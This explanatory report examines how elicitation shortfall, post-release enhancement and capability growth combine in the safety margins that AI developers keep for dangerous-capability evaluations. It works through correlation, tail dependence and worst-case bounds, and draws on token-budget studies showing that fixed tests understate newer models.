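# Correlation among elicitation shortfall, post-release enhancement and capability growth in AI safety margins

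## The three allowances and what it means for them to move together

Before AI developers release their most advanced models, they test them for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. A high enough score triggers stricter safeguards or delays the release. The score is only an estimate, and several kinds of error make it too low. A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between the measured score and the level at which the danger begins, so that these errors don't let a model reach that level unnoticed.

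In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) argued that a measurement of dangerous capability gives only a lower bound, because people keep finding cheap ways to make a finished model more capable. They proposed a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start below the level of capability considered hazardous. How wide the buffer should be depends on the size of each error and on whether the errors tend to be large at the same time.

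### One model at four points

In an invented example, a developer quickly tests a model, Heron 1, on 100 cybersecurity tasks before release. The model gets one attempt at each task, a simple scaffold and a small inference budget. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, planning steps and a loop in which to act. An inference budget is the amount of computation the model may use on a task, usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

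| Point | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Heron 1, quick test before release | 30 |
| Heron 1, thorough test on the same day (which nobody ran) | 42 |
| Heron 1 a year later, with better scaffolds | 55 |
| Heron 2, its successor, with those same scaffolds | 68 |

The three quantities are the differences between successive rows. Elicitation shortfall is the gap between what the assessment measured and what the model could do at the time with the best methods then available, here 12 tasks. Post-release enhancement is the capability that tools, scaffolds, prompting or light fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training) later add to the assessed model, here 13 tasks. Capability growth is the rise from the assessed model to later checkpoints or successors in its family before the next assessment, also 13 tasks. The three total 38 tasks. If the developer had planned to restrict access at 60 tasks,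 a score of 30 would have seemed well below the limit, but Heron 2 would have passed that limit before the next assessment.

The steps add up to the exact total because both models in the last comparison use the newer scaffolds. With the old ones, Heron 2 might have solved 52 tasks, 10 more than Heron 1. The newer scaffolds would then add 13 tasks for Heron 1 and 16 for Heron 2, and the extra 3 would count as growth or as enhancement depending on the order of measurement. Davidson and colleagues warned that gains from enhancements and from larger training runs may compound in this way. Their example was chain-of-thought prompting (telling a model to reason step by step), which typically improves bigger models more.

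The number of tasks solved is also a poor unit, because going from 30 to 42 may be easier or harder than going from 55 to 67. Effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, offers a common scale. Davidson and colleagues developed a similar measure, the compute-equivalent gain. They estimate how much training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced model's score, and divide that by the compute actually used to train the enhanced model. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks exceeds 20. These gains are factors, so they multiply. A shortfall worth a factor of 3, an enhancement worth 5 and growth worth 4 combine to a factor of 60, and their logarithms add as the tasks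 did for Heron.

The scale does not always work. Davidson and colleagues used a simple extrapolation to estimate a gain of 1,200,000 on one mathematics benchmark, and they called some of the estimates in this group implausibly high. The measure also loses its meaning when a scaffold lets a model run code or browse the web, because no amount of training would let a bare model do either. This is a problem for safety testing, where such scaffolds are among the enhancements that matter most.

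### Where the borders blur

The date of the assessment separates shortfall from enhancement. If a better scaffold existed on that day and the evaluator did not use it, the points it would have added count as shortfall. If someone invented it four months later, they count as enhancement. In practice, some cases are unclear even when the date is known, because researchers may have published a technique that nobody had yet adapted to the model, or a rival laboratory may have had one and kept it secret.

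Inference budgets raise the same difficulty. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from the commonly used 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 ± 11.0 percentage points across models. Running a model for longer is not a new technique, so on the definitions above this gain is shortfall. But if only a rich laboratory could afford 10 million tokens per problem at the time of the test, and an ordinary criminal could afford them a year later, an evaluator who cares mainly about ordinary criminals would have reason to count the same gain as enhancement.

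The border between enhancement and growth depends on what counts as "light". In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Minerva's makers used about 10% to fine-tune it on scientific papers. The same fine-tuning would look like enhancement if an outsider did it to a released model, but like growth if the developer did it and sold the result under a new version number. The label doesn't affect the total as long as every gain counts once, but it matters for working out whether the parts are correlated.

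### What the EU Code requires

European rules already require some developers to keep a margin of this kind. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts prepared the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

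That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies to the most advanced models. Under its Measure 4.1, signatories define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. When they decide whether the risk is acceptable, they must incorporate a safety margin that is appropriate for the risk and takes into account the limitations, changes and uncertainties of the risk's sources, the assessment and the safeguards. The chapter gives "capability improvements after the time of assessment" as an example for the sources, and under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as examples for the assessment.

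Under-elicitation corresponds to the elicitation shortfall. Improvements after the assessment clearly include post-release enhancement, and they seem to include at least some capability growth, since the glossary counts versions with different fine-tuning or tools as the same model. Measure 4.1 gives no formula for combining these items, so a signatory could add up a worst case for each or use a smaller total on the ground that the worst cases will rarely coincide.

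Other parts of the chapter limit the problem without solving it. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, adapting scaffolds, tools and inference compute, and must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, which should reduce the shortfall. They must also report the details of their margins to the EU's AI Office and update that report when further training, new tools or more inference compute materially change what the model can do. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. Frequent updates leave less time for enhancement and growth to accumulate, but the developer still has to decide how the allowances combine between updates.

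### Three senses of moving together

Two of these quantities could move together across models at a single date. A researcher might take twenty models released by October, measure the shortfall of each, and see a year later whether those with the largest shortfalls gained the most from new scaffolds. This would be pointless if every model had the same shortfall, but the evidence so far suggests that they do not. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran four models on three reasoning benchmarks at seven token limits, from 64 to 4,096. The ranking of the models reversed between limits on every benchmark, so a tight limit lowers the scores of some models more than others. On 3–19% of the items, accuracy fell as the limit rose, so a thorough test has to look for the best setting rather than use the largest. These limits are tiny by the standards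 of cybersecurity testing. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger budget, up to 5 million tokens, brought one model only a negligible gain on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. That model may have had little shortfall, or it may have needed a better scaffold to use the tokens.

One can instead compare generations of one family, checking whether the shortfall grows from Heron 1 to Heron 2 to Heron 3 and whether it grows most where capability increases most. Such data are scarce. McFadyen and colleagues had three successive releases in each of two families, and with so few points, almost any two quantities that rise with time will look strongly correlated.

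An allowance is the amount the developer adds to the measured capability to cover one source of understatement. For the margin, "moving together" refers to the errors that remain after the developer has set each allowance as well as it can. Suppose experience with earlier models had led Heron's developer to expect 10 tasks of shortfall, 12 of enhancement and 12 of growth, for a total of 34. The true figures were 12, 13 and 13, for a total of 38, so the errors were 2, 1 and 1.

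A combined margin is a single amount that covers all three sources at a stated level of confidence. It therefore consists of the sum of the expected values plus a reserve in case the errors add up to a large total. Expected values add the same way whether or not the quantities are dependent, so correlation leaves the sum at 34 and changes only the reserve, which has to be larger if the errors tend to share a sign.

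An invented example shows how much the senses can differ. Suppose half of all models are weak, with an average shortfall of 6 tasks and an average later enhancement of 8, and the other half are strong, with averages of 14 and 18. Within each half, both quantities vary by 2 tasks up or down, independently of each other. Across all the models, the correlation coefficient between shortfall and enhancement is about 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. A developer who knows which half a model belongs to will set allowances of 6 and 8, or of 14 and 18. Its errors come only from the independent variation, so their correlation is zero. A developer who uses the overall averages of 10 and 13 for every model makes errors that correlate at about 0.83.

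In general, if the allowances make full use of what the developer knows, the covariance of two quantities (their correlation before it is rescaled to lie between −1 and 1) splits into two terms:

Cov(shortfall, enhancement) = Cov(expected shortfall, expected enhancement) + Cov(error in shortfall, error in enhancement)

A gap that grows predictably with capability belongs in the first term on the right, so the expected value of the allowance should include it. A developer who treats the whole left-hand side as correlated error counts this pattern twice, once in larger allowances for strong models and again in a larger reserve. A developer can also underestimate correlated error. Suppose that Heron 1 is unusually good at using long runs and nobody has noticed. Its shortfall will exceed the allowance for shortfall because the test was short, and its enhancement will exceed the allowance for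 enhancement when someone builds a scaffold for long runs. Both errors have the same cause, which the developer could not see and a survey of other models might not reveal.

### Two conjectures and a rival

Models with much hidden capability may gain the most from later enhancement. A model whose abilities are hard to reach with a quick test may also have more abilities that even the best methods of the day cannot reach but later tools can. Davidson and colleagues offer indirect support. They observed that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. But size is not the same as hidden capability, and they left open how the gains scale with training compute. If the shortfall was large only because the evaluator was in a hurry, there is little reason to expect it to predict anything about the model's future.

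The other conjecture is that fast-improving families are the hardest to elicit. Evaluators learn how to get the most out of a model by working with it, and they have less time to do so when a family changes quickly. They may also keep a token limit that suited the previous generation. McFadyen and colleagues concluded that fixed-budget tests can increasingly understate the capabilities of the most advanced models as those models improve. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models in their study, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while those of later models generally kept improving at larger budgets.

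The rival conjecture is that better models leave less to elicit, because they do well on the first try with ordinary prompts. McFadyen and colleagues also provide the evidence for this. When they split a fixed budget among ten separate attempts instead of spending it on one long attempt, newer models gained less from the split on all five benchmarks they compared. Repeated submissions within a single run also tended to help newer models less on two of the five, which they attributed to newer models solving more tasks on their first submission. With six models per benchmark, these trends are only descriptive. Still, they suggest that whether a test understates newer or older models more may depend on what the evaluator left out. Too small a token budget would understate newer models more, while allowing only one attempt would understate older models more.

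All of these conjectures are about the raw quantities, and a developer who believes one of them can adjust the allowances to account for it. If newer models need ten times the tokens, the developer can raise the budget or expect a larger shortfall, and that part of the pattern no longer contributes to the error. The reserve depends more narrowly on whether, among models that looked alike to the evaluator on the day of the test, those with a larger shortfall than expected also later showed more enhancement, or more growth, than expected.

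## How correlation changes the size of a combined margin

The reserve in a combined margin must cover the sum of the errors in shortfall, enhancement and growth. Its size depends on how widely that sum varies, which depends on the correlations between the errors.

### The variance of the sum

The standard deviation of an error is a measure of its typical size, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Let x, y and z be the errors in shortfall, enhancement and growth. Each averages zero, because the expected values already include everything the developer could predict. Squaring their sum gives

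(x + y + z)² = x² + y² + z² + 2xy + 2xz + 2yz

Averaging the left side over many cases gives the variance of the total. On the right, the average of x² is the variance of the shortfall error. The average of xy is the covariance of the shortfall and enhancement errors, which equals their correlation coefficient times both standard deviations. With s, e and g as the three standard deviations, the formula becomes

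Variance of the total = s² + e² + g² + 2ρ₁se + 2ρ₂sg + 2ρ₃eg

The terms s², e² and g² are the variance that each source would cause alone. The term 2ρ₁se comes from the correlation between the errors in shortfall and enhancement. It is positive if models with a larger shortfall than expected also tend to gain more than expected from later tools, negative if they tend to gain less, and zero if the two errors are uncorrelated. In the same way, 2ρ₂sg covers shortfall and growth, and 2ρ₃eg covers enhancement and growth. Each correlation term includes the product of two standard deviations, so a strong correlation between two small errors may matter less than a weak one between two large errors.

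Laboratories that calibrate instruments have the same problem, and *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), sets general rules for it. Its formula covers any function of several quantities and weights each error by its effect on the result. In a plain sum, all the weights are 1. For many other functions the formula is only an approximation, but JCGM notes that taking logarithms turns a product into an exact sum. The formula is therefore exact for gains in effective compute that multiply. It is not exact if a scaffold helps larger models by a larger factor, a possibility that Davidson and colleagues raised.

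Correlation between two errors changes the spread of their total but not its average, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Suppose the shortfall error is either +2 or −2 tasks, with equal chances, and so is the enhancement error. If the two always have the same sign, the total is +4 or −4, and its standard deviation is 4. If they always have opposite signs, the total is always 0, and its standard deviation is 0. If they are independent, the total is +4 a quarter of the time, −4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and its standard deviation is about 2.8. The average total is zero in all three cases.

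### Two shortcuts

When every correlation is zero, the last three terms of the formula vanish and the standard deviation of the total is √(s² + e² + g²), which is the root-sum-of-squares rule. When every correlation is 1, the right side becomes (s + e + g)², so the standard deviation of the total is simply the sum s + e + g. For two sources with standard deviations of 3 and 4, the first rule gives 5 and the second gives 7. The first total is smaller because, when sources are uncorrelated, a large error in one usually comes with an ordinary error in the other.

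In an example from JCGM, ignoring correlation makes the combined uncertainty about three times too small. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. Root-sum-of-squares gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the whole series. But any error in the standard shifts all ten resistors by the same amount in the same direction, so the correct figure is 1 ohm. Similarly, if a safety evaluator uses one flawed benchmark to estimate all three allowances, the estimates may all be wrong in the same direction.

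### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer judges that its errors have standard deviations of 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute for shortfall, 0.4 for enhancement and 0.5 for growth. One order of magnitude is a factor of 10, so these are factors of about 2, 2.5 and 3.2. The errors follow a joint normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several quantities. The developer wants a reserve large enough in 95% of cases.

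In a normal distribution, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. JCGM lists nearly the same factor, 1.64, for an interval that contains 90% of cases, because that interval leaves out 5% at each end. A safety margin needs to guard only against the upper end.

The variances are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.25, which add up to 0.50. The products of the standard deviations are 0.12 for shortfall and enhancement, 0.15 for shortfall and growth, and 0.20 for enhancement and growth, which add up to 0.47. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 0.50 + 2(0.47)ρ, or 0.50 + 0.94ρ. The developer multiplies the square root of this variance by 1.645 and raises 10 to that power to get the reserve as a factor.

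| ρ for every pair | Variance of the total | Standard deviation | Reserve, orders of magnitude | Reserve as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.218 | 0.467 | 0.768 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 1.163 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 1.620 | 42 |
| 1 | 1.440 | 1.200 | 1.974 | 94 |

These factors multiply the expected values. If the expected values combine to a factor of 60, as in the earlier example, the full margin is about 870 with no correlation and about 5,700 with perfect correlation.

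Enhancement and growth have the largest standard deviations, so their correlation affects the reserve most. If only these two are correlated, at 0.5, the reserve rises from 14.6 to about 24. The same correlation between only shortfall and growth would raise it to 21, and between only shortfall and enhancement to 20. Correlations of opposite signs can largely cancel. If enhancement and growth have a correlation of 0.5 but shortfall has a correlation of −0.3 with each of them, the reserve is about 16, close to the 14.6 for independent errors.

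Correlation also makes better testing more valuable. Suppose the developer tests so thoroughly that its estimate of the shortfall has no error. With independent errors, the reserve falls from 14.6 to 11.3, a factor of about 1.3. With perfectly correlated errors, it falls from 94 to 30, a factor of about three.

The correlations may come from a single cause. Suppose each of the three errors contains a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.2, perhaps from an unnoticed ability to handle long runs, and the rest of each error is independent. The shared part accounts for less than half of each error's variance, and only 16% for growth. But because it is added three times, it contributes a standard deviation of 0.6 to the total and raises the reserve from 14.6 to 26. JCGM recommends treating a common influence as a separate quantity, which removes the correlation among the remaining errors.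 If the developer can then measure the ability to handle long runs and correct the expected values for it, the reserve drops to about 10. JCGM also advises correcting a known bias rather than enlarging the uncertainty to cover it.

These figures all assume the standard deviations are right. According to JCGM, a standard deviation estimated from ten observations of a normal quantity is uncertain by about 24%. If the true standard deviations in the example were all 24% larger than the developer's estimates, the correct reserve with independent errors would be 28, about the same as if the estimates were right but the developer had overlooked a correlation of 0.3 between every pair.

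On the logarithmic scale, where the errors add, expected values also add, whatever the correlation between the errors. The average of the total factor does depend on correlation, because a few very large factors pull it up. In the example, the average factor is about 3.8 times the median with independent errors and about 45 times the median with perfectly correlated ones. A developer who multiplies the average factors for the three sources will therefore get the average total factor only if the errors are independent.

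### Which correlations can occur together

The developer can't choose the three correlations freely. For example, they can't all be strongly negative. If shortfall is strongly negatively correlated with enhancement, and enhancement with growth, then shortfall and growth must be somewhat positively correlated.

The correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of errors, must be positive semidefinite. This means that no weighted sum of the errors can have a negative variance, since a variance is an average of squares. If the developer rescales each error to a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the sum of the three errors has variance 3 + 6ρ. This would be negative for any ρ below −0.5, so −0.5 is the lowest correlation that all three pairs can share.

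In the worked example, the reserve at this limit is a factor of only 1.9. Putting ρ = −0.52 into the formula gives a smaller reserve, about 1.5, but no three quantities can have those correlations. The variance of this particular total is still positive, so the developer has to check the correlation matrix as well as the total to find the error.

When the correlations differ, two of them limit the third. If shortfall and enhancement have correlation a, and enhancement and growth have correlation b, the correlation of shortfall and growth must lie between

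ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.8, the third correlation must be at least 0.28. An analyst who found 0.8 for two pairs and assumed zero for the third, because nobody had studied it, would be using three correlations that cannot all be true together. Such inconsistencies can easily arise when the estimates for different pairs come from different sets of models.

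### Breakthroughs that affect two sources at once

A correlation coefficient averages over all cases, most of which are ordinary, but the developer needs to know how the errors behave in the bad cases. Two sets of errors with the same correlation can differ greatly in those cases. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) describes linear correlation as a natural measure for normally distributed risks and the wider family of elliptical distributions, but argues that risk managers also need to understand dependence that linear correlation doesn't capture.

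Tail dependence is the tendency of two quantities to take extreme values together. One measure of it is how often one error exceeds its 99th percentile when the other does. This rate is 1% for independent errors and about 13% for jointly normal errors with a correlation of 0.5. For the correlated errors, it falls to about 5% at the 99.9th percentile and approaches zero as the percentile approaches 100. Using a joint normal distribution therefore means assuming that the most extreme errors hardly ever coincide, unless the correlation is perfect.

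For AI models this assumption may well be wrong. Suppose there is a 4% chance that, before the next assessment, someone discovers how to keep a model working reliably through very long tasks. If they do, outsiders build the idea into scaffolds for the released model, and the developer uses it to train the successor. Enhancement and growth then each gain an order of magnitude on top of their ordinary errors, which are independent and have the same standard deviations as before. Now suppose instead that there are two unrelated possible discoveries, each with a 4% chance, and that one affects only enhancement and the other only growth. Each source, taken separately, has the same distribution in both cases.

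| | Two separate breakthroughs | One joint breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of enhancement and growth | 0 | 0.16 |
| Reserve at 95% confidence | 23 | 29 |
| Reserve at 99% confidence | 92 | 310 |

The reserves in the table are factors above the total expected without a breakthrough. At 95% confidence the two cases are fairly close, but at 99% the joint breakthrough more than triples the reserve. The correlation of 0.16 is a poor guide to this increase. If the developer put the correct standard deviations and correlation into the normal formula, it would get a reserve of 91 at 99% confidence, but it needs 310. The frequency of shared extremes is a better guide. When enhancement is above its 99th percentile, growth is also above its 99th percentile about 19% of the time, compared with 3% for jointly normal errors with the same correlation.

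Strictly, tail dependence requires this percentage to stay above zero all the way to the 100th percentile, and a breakthrough of fixed size does not meet that requirement. The distinction matters little in practice for a margin at 95% or 99%. Nobody can estimate such a pattern from a few ordinary years, which is a bigger problem. JCGM cautions that a stated level of confidence is itself rather uncertain, especially near 100%, because people know little about the distribution's extremes.

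### Why adding 95th percentiles is not always safe

In straight addition, the developer finds the 95th percentile of each error, which the error exceeds only 5% of the time, and adds the three. When the errors are jointly normal, the sum is an upper limit on the margin needed, and in the worked example it is 94. With other distributions, the sum can be too small, even if the errors are independent.

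If two independent sources each have a 4% chance of contributing 1 and otherwise contribute 0, each has a 95th percentile of 0, and adding those percentiles gives the developer a reserve of 0. But the chance that at least one source contributes 1 is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. This is more than 5%, so the 95th percentile of the sum is 1 and the reserve is too small.

In this example, dependence makes the 95% margin smaller. If the two jumps always happen together, the total is 2 with a 4% chance and otherwise 0, so its 95th percentile is 0, compared with 1 if the jumps are independent. At the 97th percentile, dependence makes the margin larger, because the total is 2 if the jumps coincide and 1 if they are independent. A percentile doesn't reflect how bad the cases beyond it are, so a 95% margin makes no allowance for harm that occurs only in the worst 4% of cases. This matters for a developer who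 decides that a breakthrough in scaffolds is too unlikely to need an allowance, then decides the same about a breakthrough in training.

### Limits when the dependence is unknown

Researchers in probability and finance have studied what one can conclude about a sum without knowing how its parts depend on each other. *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments* (2026) uses the usual term, dependence uncertainty, for cases where the distribution of each quantity is known but the relation between them is not. *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (Blanchet, Lam and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to Makarov (1981) and Rüschendorf (1982). The problem arises in finance when firms collect data on different products separately. AI safety has a similar problem if one study measures shortfall on some models and another measures enhancement on others.

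The margin needed to keep the chance of failure at 5% has an upper limit that holds however the three errors are related. To find it, the developer divides the 5% equally among the errors, takes the percentile that each exceeds only 1.67% of the time, and adds the three percentiles. The total error can exceed this sum only if at least one error exceeds its own percentile, and the chance of that is at most 3 × 1.67% = 5%. In the worked example, each percentile is 2.13 standard deviations above the mean, and the three add up to 2.55 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 360.

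Tail averages give a tighter limit. An error's tail average is its mean over its own worst 5% of cases, which is about 2.06 standard deviations for a normal error. Over the total's worst 5% of cases, no error can average more than its own tail average, so the sum of the three tail averages is at least as large as the total's tail average. The total's tail average is at least as large as its 95th percentile, so the sum is too. In the example, this gives a factor of about 300. The limit also holds for the two jumps. Each has a tail average of 0.8, because four of its worst five cases in a hundred are jumps, and the sum of 1.6 is above the total's true 95th percentile of 1.

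Both limits are far above the 94 that straight addition gives, although each error is still normal individually. A small example shows how the total can be so much worse than under perfect correlation. Two errors each have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as their five largest values in a hundred cases, and these values fall in the same five cases for both. If they line up perfectly, the totals are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the level that all five cases reach is only 2. If the largest value of one error is paired with the smallest of the other, and so on, every total is 6. The average is the same, but the reserve has to be three times as large to keep the number of failures below five. The worst pattern for a percentile therefore spreads the extremes evenly over all the bad cases instead of concentrating them in a few, as perfect correlation does.

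Blanchet and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for any number of errors. In the example, the formula divides the 5% tail into a middle band and a small slice for each error. For each error, it leaves out that slice at the very top of the distribution and averages the error over the band just below. The sum of the three averages is a valid upper limit for any such division, so the aim is to find the division with the lowest sum. A good choice leaves out the top 0.1% of the shortfall error, 0.3% of the enhancement error and 0.6% of the growth error, and averages each over the next 4%. The averages are about 0.63, 0.82 and 0.99 orders of magnitude, and their unrounded sum is about 2.45, a factor of roughly 280.

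In this example the minimum is the exact worst case, not just an upper limit. Blanchet and colleagues prove that the formula is exact when larger values of each error become steadily rarer beyond the chosen percentile, and *Portfolio Diversification and Concentration under Dependence Uncertainty* (2026) lists the normal, lognormal and Pareto distributions among those that eventually behave this way. Some joint pattern of three normal errors would therefore require a reserve of about 280. In that pattern, an extreme value of one error comes with moderate values of the others, and in the middle band the three errors always add up to the same total.

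Later work extends these results. *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (2025) adds limits on the difference between two percentiles of a sum, which would show how much more margin a developer might need to move from 95% to 99% confidence. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) narrows the search for the worst case to a particular class of joint distributions. Its result applies to any way of combining the quantities in which increasing one never lowers the total, so it could also cover enhancements that compound with model size.

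A developer who assumes nothing about how the errors depend on each other needs a reserve of 280, and Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that this can be very conservative. A developer who has grounds to treat the errors as jointly normal never needs more than 94. The correlation coefficient alone does not justify using 94, because many joint patterns share the same coefficient. *A duality approach to the worst case value at risk* (2009) works out limits for two quantities whose distributions and covariance are both known, and even then the worst case has to be found among the joint patterns that remain possible.

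A developer who knows the correlations but not the shapes of the distributions can need a larger reserve than one who knows the shapes but not the correlations. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, places the 95th percentile of any quantity at most 4.36 standard deviations above its mean. With the standard deviations from the example and zero correlations, this bound allows a reserve of up to about 1,200, more than four times the worst case for normal errors with unknown correlations.

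## Whether faster-improving models are harder to elicit

To choose among the reserves worked out above, a developer needs some idea of whether a large shortfall tends to come with fast capability growth. The main reason to expect this is that newer models make better use of long runs. A model that can notice a failed attack and try another keeps gaining from a longer run, while one that loses track of its work after a few steps gains little from extra tokens. A test that gives both the same inference budget therefore misses more of what the first model can do.

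Most of the evidence compares models by release date, not by how fast they are improving. The two are connected, because if each new model in a family has a larger elicitation shortfall than the one before, tests at a fixed budget also understate how much the family has improved.

### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues studied up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They tested their six main models on five of these: TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations). For cybersecurity, they reused data from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a small system to find a hidden string, and five models on The Last Ones,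 a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

The caps ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. On the five main benchmarks, all the models used the same simple scaffold. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the run could exceed what the model can read at once. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if a separate model judged that three or more answers in a row were equivalent. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each model ran every task five times in each condition. The cybersecurity data also have five runs per task, but only with feedback.

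A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. This is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit works, but generous for tasks where nobody can tell which answer is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

The table compares each cap with the largest budget that evaluators typically use.

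| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Cap, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already give models a lot of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench's typical budget, by contrast, is tiny, but a budget 600 times as large still added almost nothing. The range around the average for Humanity's Last Exam (±10.4) is about as wide as FrontierMath's, so a developer who added 12 points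 to every model's score would probably correct some far too much and others too little.

These averages don't show whether newer models gain more. One clue is which models were still improving when they reached the cap. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its success rate rose over the last doubling of the budget at a rate of at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models met this test on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks, while none did on HealthBench. The difference between generations was clearest on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off first. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6, the newest Anthropic model of the six, was still improving. With feedback, Opus 4, the oldest, was too. By contrast, among the OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro, the older GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still improving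 at the cap in both conditions, and the newer GPT-5.4 was not.

The Last Ones suggests why there may be no simple trend. Three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have got stuck early in the attack, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which had completed most of the steps. On a single benchmark, the shortfall from a low token budget may therefore rise with capability and then fall as models run out of tasks to solve. The sign of its correlation with capability would then depend on which models a researcher compared.

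A more direct measure is how steeply success rises with the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the average gain for each tenfold increase in tokens, from the point where a model first solved more than 5% of the tasks to the point where its curve flattened. Newer models' curves were clearly steeper on the capture-the-flag tasks, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but barely steeper or no steeper on the other three benchmarks in the calculation. Newer models also tended to start solving tasks at smaller budgets on all six.

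In an invented example, an older model starts solving tasks at 100,000 tokens and gains 15 points for every tenfold increase after that, so it scores 15 at 1 million tokens and 30 at 10 million. Its successor starts at 10,000 tokens and gains 25 points for every tenfold increase, so it scores 50 and 75. A test that stops at 1 million tokens misses 15 points of the older model's ability and 25 of the newer one's. This difference comes entirely from the steeper slope. If the successor started earlier but kept the old slope of 15, it would score 30 and 45, and the test would again miss 15 points. As a share of the score at 10 million tokens, however, the shortfall shrinks from a half in the older model to a third in the newer one.

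Newer models can also do more with each token. On the capture-the-flag tasks, McFadyen and colleagues' estimates imply that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a task of average difficulty, among the tasks each could solve. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, it needed about 40% as many. A low token cap therefore interferes less with easy tasks as models improve, but it interferes more with hard tasks, because older models could not solve those at any budget and so lost nothing when the evaluator stopped them early.

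### When older models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget across ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Compared with one long attempt, this raised the average score by 2.8 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, 6.3 on TerminalBench, 18.9 on Humanity's Last Exam and 28.3 on HealthBench. Splitting the budget helped newer models less on all five main benchmarks.

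They measured how the gain changed with release date using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models in which the newer model gained more, minus the number in which it gained less, divided by the total number of pairs. Six models make 15 pairs. On TerminalBench tau was −0.73, so the newer model gained less in 13 of the 15 pairs. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the correlation was weakest, tau was −0.33, so the newer model gained less in 10. The table gives tau for this and three other gains.

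| Benchmark | Tenfold increase in tokens | Ten short attempts instead of one long one | More answers, no feedback | More answers, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +0.94 | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| TerminalBench | +0.60 | −0.73 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| FrontierMath | +0.60 | −0.60 | −0.28 | +0.20 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.20 | −0.33 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.07 | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.07 |
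| HealthBench | −0.07 | −0.47 | +0.33 | +0.20 |

The first two columns differ most sharply on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, though every row except the first rests on only six models.

The two columns may partly reflect the same change in the models. Each of the ten attempts gets only a tenth of the tokens, so splitting the budget hurts a model that has learned to use long runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An attacker who can pay for ten full-length attempts doesn't have to split the budget, and the experiment did not measure how much those attempts would help each generation of models.

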